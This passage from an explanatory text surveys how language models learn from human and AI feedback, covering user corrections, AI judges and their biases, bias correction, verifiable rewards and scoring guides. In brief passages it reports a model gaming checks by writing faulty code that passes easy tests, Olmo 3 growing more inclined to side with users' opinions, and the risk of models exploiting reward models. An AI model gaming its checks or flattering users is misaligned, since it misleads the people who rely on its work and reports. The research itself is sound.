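Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is the $i$-th word or word fragment of the answer, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $o$ is the user's next message. Training raises a word's probability when $A_i$ is positive and lowers it when $A_i$ is negative. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that they wanted only yes or no. If the objection lowers the chance of continuing after "YES" from 40% to 4%, $A_i$ is $\log 0.1$, about −2.3, and the model becomes less likely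 to add the extra words. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities barely change and the model learns very little from it.

Researchers trained four models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback, and a fifth on a random selection of the same size. IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

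| Model | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Selected | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Selected | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

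Two versions of Olmo 3 improved by about a point on AlpacaEval and by less than half a point on IFEval. The results table gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those answers. A run with the users' messages shuffled between conversations would have shown more directly how much the model learned from what users wrote.

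These results are more encouraging than those of Liu and colleagues, perhaps because the method changes only the parts of an answer that the user's message affects. The vegan pasta problem remains, since a request for a vegan recipe would still make the word "cheese" less likely for the next person. Qwen3-4B got worse on the hard prompts, as did Qwen3-8B when trained on random conversations.

When a model serves one person, the aim is to learn that person's tastes. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, Qwen3-4B's answers suited this user better than the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste, the model soon adapted. However, a single language model played both the user and the judge, so the feedback was far more consistent than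 a person's would be, and the judge had instructions to ignore factual accuracy. The researchers also warn that a user could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in the same way, because the method cannot distinguish malicious corrections from honest ones.

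## Replacing human raters with AI judges or checkable answers

A rater's label or a user's correction is worth collecting only if no cheaper source provides the same information. Developers have two main alternatives. A language model can act as an AI judge, comparing or scoring responses in place of a person. When a question has a known answer, a program can check the response.

AI judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent.

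### How a model labels a pair

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was the first documented large-scale use of AI labels. Its developers wrote a list of principles, called the constitution, on matters such as whether an answer is truthful or encourages violence. The model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, then learned to imitate the revisions. Next, a model received a prompt, two responses and some of the principles, and picked the response that better fitted the principles. Its choices became preference labels, and training continued as in RLHF. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), AI labels covered only harmlessness in Anthropic's original version, and people still labelled helpfulness.

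In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) labelled pairs of responses by giving a model instructions and two numbered responses, then asking it to explain which was better. They added the explanation to the prompt and measured how likely the model was to continue with "1" or "2". This produces a soft label, such as 70% for the first response, which gives the reward model more information than a bare choice would.

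The order of the answers can sway the judge, so Lee and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. If a judge gives the cold-water answer about the wool jumper an 80% chance when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 65%, so the judge favours that answer overall. If the judge gave 80% to whichever answer came first and 20% to the other, the average would be 50%, and the reward model would learn to score the two answers equally.

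### Google's comparison of AI and human labels

Lee and colleagues at Google ran the kind of test that was missing for Olmo 3, changing only the source of the labels. A large PaLM 2 model labelled pairs of outputs that people had already labelled, and the researchers trained one reward model on each set of labels. They used the reward models to train policies from a much smaller version of PaLM 2, and people compared the policies' outputs.

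| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on AI labels beats the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Policy trained on human labels beats the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Policy trained on AI labels beats policy trained on human labels | 50% | 52% |

Human and AI labels did equally well, within the margin of error. But on conversations designed to provoke harmful answers, people rated 64% of the starting model's responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels.

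This is strong evidence that a 2023 language model could supply most of what the raters' labels contained. PaLM 2 had been trained to follow instructions but had not been through reinforcement learning, so it wasn't reproducing preferences learned that way. People judged the final outputs, so an AI judge's preferences cannot explain the result.

But the human labels were not especially good. The conversations came from HH-RLHF, where agreement was low and both responses were bad in many harmlessness pairs. The AI judge matched or beat those raters, but this doesn't show how it would have done against people with more time, better tools or clearer instructions.

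Lee and colleagues also report that the judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, compared with 73% to 77% agreement between people. The 78% slightly overstates the judge's agreement, because the study kept only the pairs on which raters had been highly confident. With the best prompts, the judge agreed with human labels 69% of the time on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness.

A much weaker judge also worked. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched the human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet people preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. If the disagreements were random errors, the smaller judge would need about five times as many labels as the larger one to give an equally clear signal, and the dataset was evidently large enough for that. The researchers then had the same small model score each response directly during reinforcement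 learning, without a separate reward model. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting policy to the one trained with a reward model. Training a reward model on labels apparently loses some of the information in the judge's assessments.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Gao and colleagues, in their paper on preference noise, collected published figures on how often labels contradict a reference. On MT-Bench, AI judges contradicted it in 15% to 34% of cases and crowd workers in 19% to 37%. On Chatbot Arena, the range for AI judges was 22% to 36%. For summaries the figure is 22%, which is 100% minus Lee's 78% agreement rate. This treats every disagreement with a rater as the model's mistake, although the rater must sometimes have been wrong.

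By these figures, AI judges contradict the reference about as often as crowd workers do, but their errors follow a different pattern. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This seems to understate human bias, given how readily raters favour length and a confident tone. But a thousand raters will differ in some of their biases, whereas a single judge brings the same biases to every label. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three biases that earlier work had found in AI judges: they favour longer answers, answers in the first position, and answers from models similar to themselves.

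Asking a judge again does not remove such errors. In the earlier example, a panel of five independent raters reached the right majority verdict 90% of the time. If an AI judge is right 85% of the time and repeats its mistakes, the majority of five verdicts from it is still right 85% of the time. The panel costs at least five dollars a pair and the AI a few cents, so a developer might reasonably accept the lower accuracy. If the raters share a bias, the panel may be no more accurate than the AI.

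Reversing the order of the responses is a useful test for position bias, but it doesn't catch other errors. In a small experiment described in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 79.5% to 83.3% of pairs, and the researchers trained only on those pairs. But a judge that always chose the longer response would also give the same verdict in both orders. So would the judge that overlooked corrected answers in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, if it overlooked them in both orders.

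### Using a few human labels to correct many AI labels

Xia and colleagues warn that adding some human labels to a large set of AI labels doesn't generally remove the AI judge's bias. For example, suppose a judge picks the longer response in 70% of 100,000 pairs, and people relabel 2,000 of those pairs and pick the longer response in 55% of them. Replacing the 2,000 labels lowers the overall share only from 70% to 69.7%.

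It is better to use the human labels to measure the bias and then subtract it. On the pairs that both have labelled, the judge picks the longer response 15 percentage points too often. Subtracting 15 from 70 gives 55%, and with 2,000 human labels chance moves that estimate by only about one point. Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI}}(\text{all pairs}) - \big[L_{\text{AI}}(\text{shared pairs}) - L_{\text{human}}(\text{shared pairs})\big]$$

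Here $L_{\text{AI}}$ is the average loss with the judge's labels, $L_{\text{human}}$ is the average loss with people's labels, and the shared pairs have both kinds of label. The method also reweights the shared pairs if their responses came from a different model.

On Anthropic's conversations, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels won 55.3% of comparisons. The corrected loss won 67.1%, close to the 68.0% from using only human labels. But Xia and colleagues simulated the judge by flipping 40% of the human labels at random, which doesn't reproduce the biases that motivate the method. In a more realistic test, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stood in for the human raters and a 1.7-billion-parameter one served as the judge. The corrected loss won 79.1% of comparisons, and ordinary DPO won 72.3%. The researchers used the same 30-billion-parameter model as the inferior judge in a test of a related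 method. None of the experiments uses both real human labels and a real judge's labels, so how well the correction removes actual judge bias remains untested.

A developer can also choose which pairs people label. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with a given mix of human and AI labels, then picked the most promising mix. That mix produced better reward models than either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

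In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train policies. GPT-4o labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported each label. They reversed the labels that the scores contradicted most and used human labels for the next most doubtful pairs. They kept the pairs whose labels had strong support, left out many of the uncertain ones, trained a new reward model and repeated the process. The final reward model relabelled the whole dataset for DPO. The table shows win rates over the starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

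| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for 6–7% of pairs at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for 6–7% of pairs, chosen as above | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

AI labels did almost as well as human ones on summaries, as Lee and colleagues had found, but they did not improve the starting model on HH-RLHF. Different judges, prompts and policies, or the use of an AI evaluator, could explain why the HH-RLHF result conflicts with Lee's.

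The human labels had a large effect despite their small number. Without them, five rounds of the procedure raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%, whereas with them it reached 87.7%. That figure is a little suspicious, because reward models in other studies of this dataset usually predicted raters' choices about 70% of the time. The labels that counted as human here were therefore probably more uniform than the originals. Real raters, who make mistakes and differ in taste, might have helped less.

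A small number of human labels beat a complete set. Xu and colleagues attribute this to filtering, which kept noisy human labels out of the reward model's training data. If they are right, part of the gain comes from a step that can also remove minority tastes.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Verifiable rewards require no judge. The best-known example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025 alongside a more polished model, R1. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and gave it no demonstrations. The model received one reward for a correct final answer, which a program checked by comparing it with the known solution or running code against tests. It received another for putting its reasoning between set markers. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because it expected the model being trained to exploit one.

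The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, then $A$ is about 1.7 for the right answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

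R1-Zero's first-attempt success rate on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its reasoning became longer, and it began to check and revise its work, although no rater had shown it how or rewarded it for doing so.

The reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages. The rewards didn't discourage this, since a correct answer earned full marks however confusing the working was. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with several thousand readable examples. It also added a reward for keeping to one language because people find such text easier to follow, although the reward slightly reduced performance on the tests. The last stage of training combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. So DeepSeek went back to using preference data for requests that a program couldn't check, although by its later account an earlier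 DeepSeek model had chosen the better response in the helpfulness pairs.

The quality of automatic checks depends on the people who write them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the model learned to write programs that passed the two easiest tests but were still faulty. Even a perfect check would miss changes in behavior it doesn't measure. For example, Olmo 3 became much more likely to side with users' opinions during its training on verifiable rewards.

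### The argument that raters set a ceiling

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, object in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A system trained on such judgements learns what people expect to work. If it finds a plan that is better than the rater realises, the plan gets a low score and training discourages it. Adding raters would reduce noise but would not fix this error, which comes from the limits of what people know.

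Silver and Sutton would rather base rewards on consequences. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. People can still supply some of these rewards by reporting what happened, such as whether a cake made from the system's recipe tasted good. The user who wrote back that the jumper had shrunk was reporting a consequence in this way, while a rater who had never washed wool and chose the friendlier answer was giving the kind of feedback Silver and Sutton distrust.

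R1-Zero supports part of this argument, as does the finding by Wen and colleagues that training on correct answers improved accuracy where training on people's approval had not. But both cases involve questions with known answers, and most requests to a chatbot have none. No program can confirm that a letter of condolence is kind or that a joke is funny. Consequences take time to appear and can be hard to trace to a single answer, and someone has to decide which ones count. A health assistant rewarded only for a lower heart rate, for example, might tell its users to stop exercising.

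Raters' limits are also less fixed than the argument implies. People often recognise a good solution they could not have found, and help lets them recognise more. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues got much better labels when raters could search for facts and have code run. The limits still hold when raters cannot check an answer and have to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

### Scoring guides

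For many requests, some parts of a good answer are easy to check even though the whole is not. Developers have begun to use this by giving an AI judge a scoring guide, or rubric, for each prompt. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some criteria are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts and taking each from a different culture and period. Others are matters of degree, such as using engaging language. The judge checks each criterion, and the combined score becomes the reward.

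Writing a guide for every prompt by hand would be expensive, so a language model usually does it. In a prompt for science questions that Lambert reproduces, the model receives an ideal answer and writes seven to 20 criteria. Desirable features get weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes get −1 or −2. A guide for the jumper question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
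|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cold water | 5 | yes | no |
| Says to blot the stain, not rub it | 3 | yes | yes |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | no | yes |
| Recommends hot water | −2 | no | yes |
| Total | | 8 | 2 |

The guide makes the reasons for the score visible, and anyone who disagrees can change a line. But it rewards only what its writer thought of. If the writer had forgotten about water temperature, response B would win by 4 to 3 and the policy would learn to give advice that ruins jumpers. The weights also determine how much tone counts relative to accuracy, as a single reward score does, but in the guide that choice is written down.

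Lambert's book, revised in 2026, treats scoring guides as an established way to improve scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, where individual criteria are fairly easy to check. The evidence he summarises does not show that guides match human judgement on matters of taste. The AI judge still has to decide, with its usual biases, whether a text meets a criterion such as "conveys a sense of intrigue".

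People can also help write the guides. The 2026 work on long research reports, discussed earlier, learned its guides from experts' preferences. The experts' choices label the pairs they saw and also shape the criteria for new prompts.

### What people still do

Developers seldom publish how much human preference data they use, and practice varies among the projects that describe their methods. Olmo 3 used no human preference labels, whereas Lambert reports that NVIDIA has combined AI feedback with human preferences bought from Scale AI. He adds that companies widely regard human data as a major technical advantage. He also says that nobody has studied whether it gives finer control over a finished product, so this belief could be right despite little public evidence. He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add people as a project grows.

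Even a developer who buys no labels needs somebody to write the principles. People then make a few large decisions instead of thousands of small ones. A badly worded principle can bias every label that depends on it, while a careless rater's mistake spoils only one. Anthropic has experimented with letting outside groups write principles for its models, which at least involves more people in those decisions.

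AI judges suit some of the purposes Coyne distinguishes better than others. If labels are meant to extend the designers' judgement, an AI judge that follows written principles may do this more faithfully than a tired contractor. If labels are meant to show what a community finds offensive, the AI judge's opinions are useful only after someone has compared them with the opinions of community members. And if the public is supposed to decide how a model behaves, an AI judge has no standing to vote on the public's behalf.

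People also have to check the judge. In *RLTHF*, Xu and colleagues ask users about fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, chosen from those that should be easiest, to catch serious misunderstandings. A check this small can show that a judge has misread the task, but it won't find subtle biases on hard pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that their doubts about human labels apply wherever human judgement is the standard, including in constitutional AI. If the people checking a judge have no real preference about a pair, the judge's agreement with them proves little.

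Lee and colleagues, whose results are among the most favourable to AI labels, warn against relying on them in medicine, law and employment. They think trained experts who follow strict policies should remain the standard in these fields. The study by Jafari and colleagues shows how much depends on those policies. Its three qualified psychiatrists disagreed about whether a chatbot must remind people that it isn't a professional, and an AI judge would need an answer to that question before it could label any pairs.
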